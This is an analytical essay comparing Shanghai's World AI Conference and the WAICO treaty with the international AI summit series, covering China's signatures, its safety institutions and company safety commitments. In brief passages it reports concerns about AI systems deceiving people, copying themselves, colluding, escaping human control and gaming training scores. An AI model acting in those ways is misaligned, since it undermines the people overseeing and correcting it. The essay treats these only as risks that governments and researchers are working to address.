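# Is Shanghai's World AI Conference a rival or a complement to the international AI summits?

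## The Shanghai conference, the four summits and China's part in them

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a trade fair and policy meeting that Chinese government bodies and the city of Shanghai have held every year since 2018. Companies exhibit robots, chips and software there, and since 2024 ministers and officials have met alongside the fair in a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. At the July 2026 conference, 29 countries founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The international AI summits are a separate series that the British government started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. At each summit, governments endorsed a joint statement on AI.

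Both venues bring governments together to talk about managing AI, so do they compete? A rival, in the plain sense, is a venue that does the same job as another and draws members, attention or authority away from it. A complement does a different job, or reaches different participants, so that each venue is more useful because the other exists. Four tests help to tell which description fits:

- Do the two venues do the same job?
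- Do they share participants?
- Do their agendas conflict?
- Does joining one cost a country its place in the other?

A yes to the last question would be the clearest sign of rivalry, because a government that can attend both loses little by doing so. Shared participants are harder to interpret, since they may mean that two hosts are competing for the same guests or that the guests find both events useful.

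### From industry fair to governance venue

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. In 2017 the Chinese government published its first dedicated AI strategy, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces the conference to that strategy and to Shanghai's eagerness to carry it out. The city's AI plan for 2019 to 2021 described the conference as one of several platforms for gathering innovation resources from around the world. Governance was a minor theme, but Xi Jinping wrote in a letter to the first conference, in 2018, that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries would have to explore them together. The best-known moment of the early years was a 2019 stage debate between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company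 Alibaba.

The conference changed in 2024, when the organizers added the High-Level Meeting and issued a statement of principles. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has five parts, and the one on development comes before the one on safety. The development part undertakes to promote "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and avoid technical barriers, wording that fits China's long-running complaint about American limits on chip exports. The safety part encourages countries to build a testing and assessment system based on levels of AI risk, in light of their own national conditions. The declaration also supports the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI governance and calls for a greater voice for developing countries. Thome writes of "signatories" to the declaration, but the text names none and doesn't show which governments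 other than China's support it.

A year later Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, proposed the organization that became WAICO, and warned that global AI governance was fragmented. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology: infrastructure, data, open-source software, industrial uses, energy. Under point 10, on safety, governments would sort AI systems into categories and tiers for oversight, test them for risk, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Under point 11 they would support two new UN mechanisms, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Point 12 covers capacity-building, which means helping countries build and use AI themselves by providing training, computing power, data and models.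 The plan calls on leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", among other things.

The plan has no deadlines and no procedure for checking whether anyone has acted on it. It also lists no signatories, although China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that the conference had "adopted" it. The plan is a useful guide to what Beijing wants but weak evidence that other governments have agreed to anything.

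### The July 2026 conference

Xi attended the conference in person for the first time in July 2026 and gave the keynote. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for steady refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Loss of control is the risk that an advanced AI system acts beyond people's ability to direct or stop it. In the same passage, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That complaint applies to the United States, which justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds, and it is the point in the speech where the two agendas conflict most openly.

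In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati was not convinced that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest but real shift. Lu wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and that Beijing has a reason to show it shares other countries' worries now that Chinese models are close to the best in the world. A speech is not a policy, but Xi's moved Shanghai's language on this subject closer to that of the early summits.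 The phrase "loss of control" appears in neither the 2024 declaration nor the 2025 plan, while governments at Bletchley and Seoul had put related dangers into their joint texts.

The conference is still mainly a very large fair. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, described in the DigiChina forum an expo hall packed with visitors looking at humanoid robots while the leaders spoke in a building across the street. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, about 80 of which sent someone to the High-Level Meeting. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported more than 400,000 visitors and 1,117 exhibiting companies. Buyers expressed interest in purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan, about $3 billion, up 25 percent on the year before.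 These figures come from the hosts, and the intended purchases may not all become sales. Even if the figures are heavily inflated, none of the summits was designed to do business on this scale. The conference also produced two new policy documents, one on AI cooperation and development and one on the ethical governance of AI.

The guest list has changed along with the program. In 2025, representatives of a little over 40 countries and international organizations came to the opening ceremony. The 2026 total was 102, though the two counts do not measure quite the same thing. According to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2026), the guests in 2026 included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime minister of Thailand, an assistant to Russia's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Kazakhstan and Thailand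 had both signed the Paris summit's statement the year before. Russia was on none of the lists from Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, so Shanghai reached a government that the early summits did not.

American participation has declined. Musk, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger all spoke at earlier conferences, but Thome found no comparably prominent Western figure on the 2026 program.

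### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. His decision to invite China caused a dispute in the Conservative Party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her argument that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything it agreed at such a meeting. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, spoke of appeasement. But Bob Seely, one of the party's China hawks and a member of the foreign affairs committee, thought the invitation was broadly good news, though he accepted the risk that China would find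 out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

Sunak answered that nobody could have a serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. After the summit, he said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said China would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a comment published two days before the summit opened, took a middle view. It argued that the summit could strengthen Britain's position in AI governance, provided that Britain handled China delicately.

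The British government planned to admit the Chinese delegation on the first day of the meeting only and to keep the second for "like-minded" countries. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's science ministry later said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended the senior meeting on the second day. Britain had not listed Wu as a participant, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. Wu was junior to the others at the meeting, who included the US vice president.

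The main product was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by the European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a second, narrower and more practical agreement, like-minded governments and AI companies promised to work together on testing new models before release. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute able to do such testing. China did not join the testing agreement, and its science ministry declined to say why.

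### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes in a network, and AI companies made voluntary promises on severe risks, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

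China attended the ministers' sessions at the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign their statement. The summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with the names of 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) confirms that China was at the sessions and was not among the governments that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same on the day.

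China stayed out of the most technical text of the series. In it, the ministers planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risk would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

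### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and widened the agenda so that safety became one theme among several. The participants launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on the energy use of AI and planned a network of observatories on AI and work. China sent a much more senior representative than before, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as Xi's special representative.

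This time China signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. In HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a British government spokesperson said the government had found too little of practical use in the text on global governance. The new American administration, which also declined to sign, was hostile to global AI governance in general.

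The Paris statement, signed by France, Germany, Japan and Canada among others, lists four upcoming events at which the signatories mean "to follow up on our commitments". One is the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC). This is limited evidence, since it is one line in a long communiqué and nobody promised to do anything in particular in Shanghai. Still, governments that regarded WAIC as a hostile venue would be unlikely to have listed it. At least in early 2025, most of the countries at Paris saw no conflict between attending the summits and attending WAIC.

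### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. Participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) organized their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. The Indian government's list of them, carried by ThePrint (2026), includes democratizing AI resources, developing human capital, AI for science and "secure & trusted AI". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

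China, the United States and Britain came back together on the nonbinding text. All three were among the 88 countries and international organizations that had endorsed it by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

| Text | Names on the list | China | United States | Britain |
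|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organizations | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

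China has signed declarations at three of the four summits, as many as the United States and Britain each have, so by that measure it is an ordinary member of the series. It accepted broad statements of principle but did not sign the texts that dealt with testing and risk thresholds.

The summits' topics have also moved closer to Shanghai's. In 2023 the Bletchley summit focused on frontier safety, while the Shanghai conference focused on industry. By 2026 the governments in New Delhi were discussing access to computing resources, skills and economic growth, all of which the 2025 Action Plan also covers. This overlap makes a clash of agendas less likely, but it also weakens the argument that the venues complement each other by doing different work.

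### Hosts, invitations and follow-up

The Chinese government hosts WAIC in Shanghai every July and sets its political program, and companies and the public attend in large numbers regardless of the diplomacy. Each international summit is hosted by whichever government volunteers, and that government chooses the guests and the theme. Even the name has changed every time, from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit. The series has no rule about who attends, so Britain could limit a Chinese vice minister's involvement in 2023, and France could receive a vice premier fifteen months later.

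The summit series has no secretariat or headquarters. Participants at Bletchley thought summits should be held about every six months, but the gap grew to nine months before Paris and a year before New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The Shanghai conference has a fixed annual date and now also has WAICO, an organization with a permanent seat.

Follow-up has been uneven at both the summits and the Shanghai conference. Bengio's group delivered an interim report in time for Seoul, and more countries founded safety institutes, but the Paris statement omits the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring there. In Shanghai, Li's proposal of July 2025 became a signed agreement within a year, which is quick for a treaty body. The safety measures in the Action Plan still have no timetable.

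## Safety researchers and company promises that link the two

The Chinese government stayed out of the summits' agreements on testing and risk thresholds, but Chinese scientists and companies have joined related work. Some of the scientists speak at the Shanghai conference in July and contribute to the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley Park. A few of the companies signed the Seoul commitments, and many more signed a Chinese set of promises. None of these scientists or companies can commit a government to anything, so their work is better evidence of shared participants and ideas than of state policy.

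### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, is active at both the World AI Conference and the international AI summits. Its founder, Brian Tse, previously worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and consulted for OpenAI. Tse called Concordia an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Concordia sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks, and brings together experts from different countries.

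Concordia runs a safety forum at WAIC, and Yoshua Bengio spoke at the July 2024 edition (Concordia AI, 2024). The 2026 forum covered frontier models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Bengio spoke again, along with the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia also launched a new version of its public platform for monitoring frontier model risks at the 2026 conference.

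Concordia AI took part in the Paris summit, according to its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of the report led by Bengio. Tse also sits on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a safety research document from Singapore. Other committee members include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two prominent Chinese academics, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

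In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. Concordia could describe opinion in China but could not speak for the Chinese government. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

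It is unclear who pays for Concordia's work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figures for how much funding independent safety researchers in China receive. Foreign nonprofits that want to finance work there must register an office or send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. China's charity law also requires charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, so a group that takes no state money may still not be independent of the state.

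Concordia's advisory work also brings it close to the officials and companies whose conduct it studies, but it still publishes results unfavorable to Chinese developers. Its platform compares 47 frontier models on capability and safety, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models score highest on safety, with Chinese models further behind. Concordia publishes these scores in Chinese and English, apparently without trouble. This is good evidence that it is independent in technical matters, but weaker evidence that it could openly oppose a government policy.

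### Western scientists in Shanghai

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, apparently made his first visit to China for WAIC 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records keynotes by Hinton and Bengio, and a panel with Russell and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) reports that Bengio and the American computer scientist John Hopcroft attended the 2026 conference, so the famous Western guests missing that year were mainly executives and politicians.

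Hinton's case for going rests on his 2025 keynote argument that no country wants AI to take control away from people, so governments can cooperate to prevent that even while they compete over other things. He added that they could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how to make it more capable. According to the official Chinese account of his meeting with science ministry officials during the conference, he said that AI must stay under human control and called it "a promising area for global cooperation".

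Scientists made the same case together in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that leading researchers from China, the United States and Canada began in 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records, they called AI safety a "global public good". Their fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before WAIC, and produced a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. The signatories made three requests:

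- Developers of frontier AI should give assurances that their systems are safe.
- Countries should commit to red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do, in a form that others can verify.
- Governments and companies should invest in systems that are safe by design.

The group's earlier statements had mostly treated these dangers as future ones. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Tse signed, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and a founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. China's government had not signed the Seoul ministers' text on such risks a year earlier, but prominent Chinese figures had now personally signed a similar warning.

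Critics have three main worries about such visits. One is that well-known scientists lend respectability to a state event. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, called WAIC a "shopfront" for China's AI products and ideas about governance. A Nobel laureate on stage makes the display more attractive even if his whole speech is about danger. In return, Hinton and Bengio spoke in the conference's most prominent forum, and Hinton met senior officials in private. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on whether the officials were listening, and the official accounts of Hinton's meetings don't reveal which risks he discussed.

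Another worry is that useful knowledge will leak. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation which found that MIT, Stanford and Oxford had worked extensively with two state-backed Chinese laboratories linked to surveillance, and that some of the research acknowledged American and British government funding. But that evidence concerns joint research, in which partners may share methods and data. A keynote or a public statement reveals much less. Hinton's distinction between safety and capability methods addresses part of the worry, though the two can overlap. For example, developers can also use a good test of a model's hacking skill as a target for training a model to hack better.

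Some of the Chinese participants have direct access to China's leaders, although skeptics doubt that they have any influence. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at WAIC that July that systems in charge of their own training could escape human control. The field has also grown since *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, described only one significant group, Anyuan (Concordia's Chinese name). By July 2026 Concordia had identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities.

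Access has not always led to agreement, however. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. China's AI regulator did flag the risk in September 2026, but that is hard to trace to any particular meeting.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

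Existing Chinese institutions launched a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the Paris summit in February 2025. They present it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated the launch as an important sign of how China's safety debate was changing. At WAIC 2025, an official of China's main planning agency confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA's members had set it up "with the support of the government".

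CnAISDA then became active in Shanghai. In 2025 it organized the first WAIC plenary session devoted explicitly to safety. At that session Yu Xiaohui, head of the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for AI International Governance (2026), a Tsinghua University center that co-hosted it. Chinese institutions introduced CnAISDA at a summit, and it has done much of its visible work at WAIC. This fits the description of the venues as complements.

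Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who attended WAIC in both 2025 and 2026, argues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Beijing is building a network of safety institutions, so foreigners are mistaken to look for a single Chinese safety institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself, supplies much of the network's technical tooling, including OpenCompass, a widely used testing system. Tsinghua and a Beijing institute led by the researcher Zeng Yi work on which risks to test for and how national and international rules should cover them. The network also includes CAICT and a national standards committee.

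At a UN technology meeting in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT also invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Triolo also points out a serious limit. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, receives government support and does commercial work, and may also have to judge its competitors' models. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

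American law doesn't give the government a general power of this kind either. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. But Tanner and colleagues note that the US testing center already has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the main company promises to come out of the summits. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese signatory, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, endorsed a separate set of promises from China's AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT.

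CAICT and CnAISDA presented a revised version at WAIC 2025. Five more companies had joined by then: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, with the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced | No thresholds. The 2025 version adds a general promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" |
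| Published frameworks | Each company publishes its own safety framework by the Paris summit | No such duty. A website lists 43 common practices in brief |
| Promise not to deploy | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Test for safety. The 2025 version adds closer assessment of misuse in high-risk settings |
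| Outside scrutiny | Consider outside evaluations, and explain what part outsiders play, if any | Be transparent about models and share experience internationally. No promise of outside evaluation |

To keep the Seoul commitments, a company has to say in advance what would make it hold back a model. The Chinese signatories promise work such as setting up safety teams and protecting data, but they don't name a point at which they would hold a model back. Concordia AI found that the revised text doesn't define the frontier risks it covers, and that the published practices are too generic to show what any one company does.

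The Seoul text has stronger wording, but it too is voluntary and lets each company choose its own thresholds. After WAIC 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance around the world as patchy and reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It is unclear whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI fulfilled them in 2026. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages that September, a cautious step that doesn't replace a published framework.

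The nearest Chinese equivalent to such a framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed the commitments at Seoul, published it with Concordia in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between systems and AI research that runs without human control. It proposes red lines for these risks and indicators that give earlier warning. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against both.

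The framework therefore supplies the thresholds that the Chinese company commitments lack, in a form that a Seoul signatory would recognize, though no company has to adopt it. It also shows that researchers can bring ideas from the summits to Shanghai without a government's signature.

CAICT relies on companies to volunteer for its safety evaluations. It invited them to register for the first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents.

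### Real research or mere compliance?

Triolo left WAIC 2026 convinced that foreign governments should take China's safety community seriously. He wrote that Shanghai AI Laboratory increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem to work on throughout a model's development, rather than mainly as content moderation.

Alvin Graylin, a colleague at the Asia Society who attended the same conference, was less positive, finding that China's leading labs generally treat safety "as a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". The labs follow government rules and already find them burdensome. Those rules mostly concern keeping AI output within the state's limits on content, and loss of control is largely absent from the labs' priorities. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because labs short of computing power cut corners on testing.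 Chinese labs have an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is plausible.

Triolo mainly describes research institutes and evaluators, while Graylin describes the companies, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Concordia's findings fit both. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and most of the key groups are at universities. Its monitoring report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Loss of control is the danger Hinton and Bengio came to Shanghai to discuss, so on the evidence up to July, Graylin's account better describes what companies do.

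Some companies have since acted on safety. By October 2026, Concordia AI had reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was trying to stop agents from gaming the scores used to train them. It also reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had taken steps to curb their use for cyberattacks. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Moonshot's steps address misuse, which fits easily with a habit of compliance, while DeepSeek's work comes closer to the problem of controlling AI systems.

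## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike the declarations and voluntary promises, it is a treaty, the only one to come out of either the Shanghai conference or the summits. It covers many of the same subjects as the United Nations' work on AI, so WAICO may end up competing with the UN more than with the summits.

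### From proposal to first ratification

Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025), Xi wanted a body that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good". President Trump had already flown home, and Xi also promoted China's cheaper AI models at the summit. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

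The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories, along with a deputy head of the Russian president's office. Esther Dweck, minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Five more countries signed on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed through their diplomats in China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

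China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November through the NPC Standing Committee's one-sentence *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes and Looks Forward to More Countries Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

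The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it, and on 9 November it was probably still two ratifications short. Until it takes effect, the "founding members" are signatories to the treaty, and the organization cannot hold a formal meeting or collect dues.

### What the treaty sets up

On 18 July the Hungarian lawyer András Hárs complained that the treaty's text was not yet public, so outsiders knew little about admission, structure or budget (Hárs 2026, *WAICO emerges*). The Digital Watch Observatory, a website that tracks digital policy, has since posted the text. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has written a commentary on the treaty's main articles.

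Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. It is to make human-centered AI available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal jointly with the risks of AI. Article 3 restricts it to civilian AI and lists what it will do:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
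- coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- promote joint science and open-source software;
- promote global governance and "convergence" with the UN process;
- work with other international organizations.

Safety is among WAICO's purposes, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing advanced models or setting risk thresholds. WAICO therefore does not take over the work that ministers began at Seoul. It could discuss testing and thresholds as part of its work on governance rules, but the treaty does not require it to.

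The organization has a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson at an annual session, taking fair geographical spread into account, but the treaty doesn't define the chairperson's powers. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow developments in China, the Council can also create working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. A Western government could therefore attend without joining if the Council agreed.

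The Council needs two-thirds of all members present to make a decision, and it first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, so China has no veto under this rule. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18.

With only three members, two would form a quorum under this rule. Both would have to agree to reach a two-thirds majority unless one abstained, so Magliveras's warning that one vote could carry a decision applies only in that case. His larger worry still holds, because two countries could make decisions for a body that calls itself a world organization. The Council also adopts the financial rules, approves new members and decides how much each country pays. The countries that ratify first could settle much of this before the others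 have a vote.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that follows the one used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts countries into ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organization's purposes. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund WAICO, and the Council would have to judge whether their money was influencing the organization's work.

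Any state may apply to join, and the treaty sets no criteria. To leave, a member must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. The only specific duty on members that Magliveras discusses is paying contributions. CCTV News' *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, adds that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. If that holds, a country can join WAICO and still take part in the summits. The drawback of such easy terms is that WAICO requires almost nothing of its members on safety. Magliveras thinks it could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty, which would make membership a more serious choice.

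SESEC noted after the summer signings that WAICO was still settling its leadership. The Council has also yet to make the decisions that will determine the size of the budget and each member's share.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's list has 37 members, one short of the number Guo gave in November. It counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined soon afterwards | Total |
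|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
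| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

A Chinese science exchange center estimates that these countries hold nearly half of the world's land and people. China itself accounts for a large part of that. Support is strongest in the regions near China, where every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan has signed, as have seven countries in Southeast Asia. In Africa, 13 of about 55 countries have signed. Hárs thought the ten African signatories at the ceremony were surprisingly few, given China's influence on the continent. Nigeria and Egypt still have not signed.

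No European Union member has joined, and neither have the United States, Japan or Australia. None of the four governments that hosted the summits has joined either. Britain, South Korea and France are American allies, so their absence is unsurprising.

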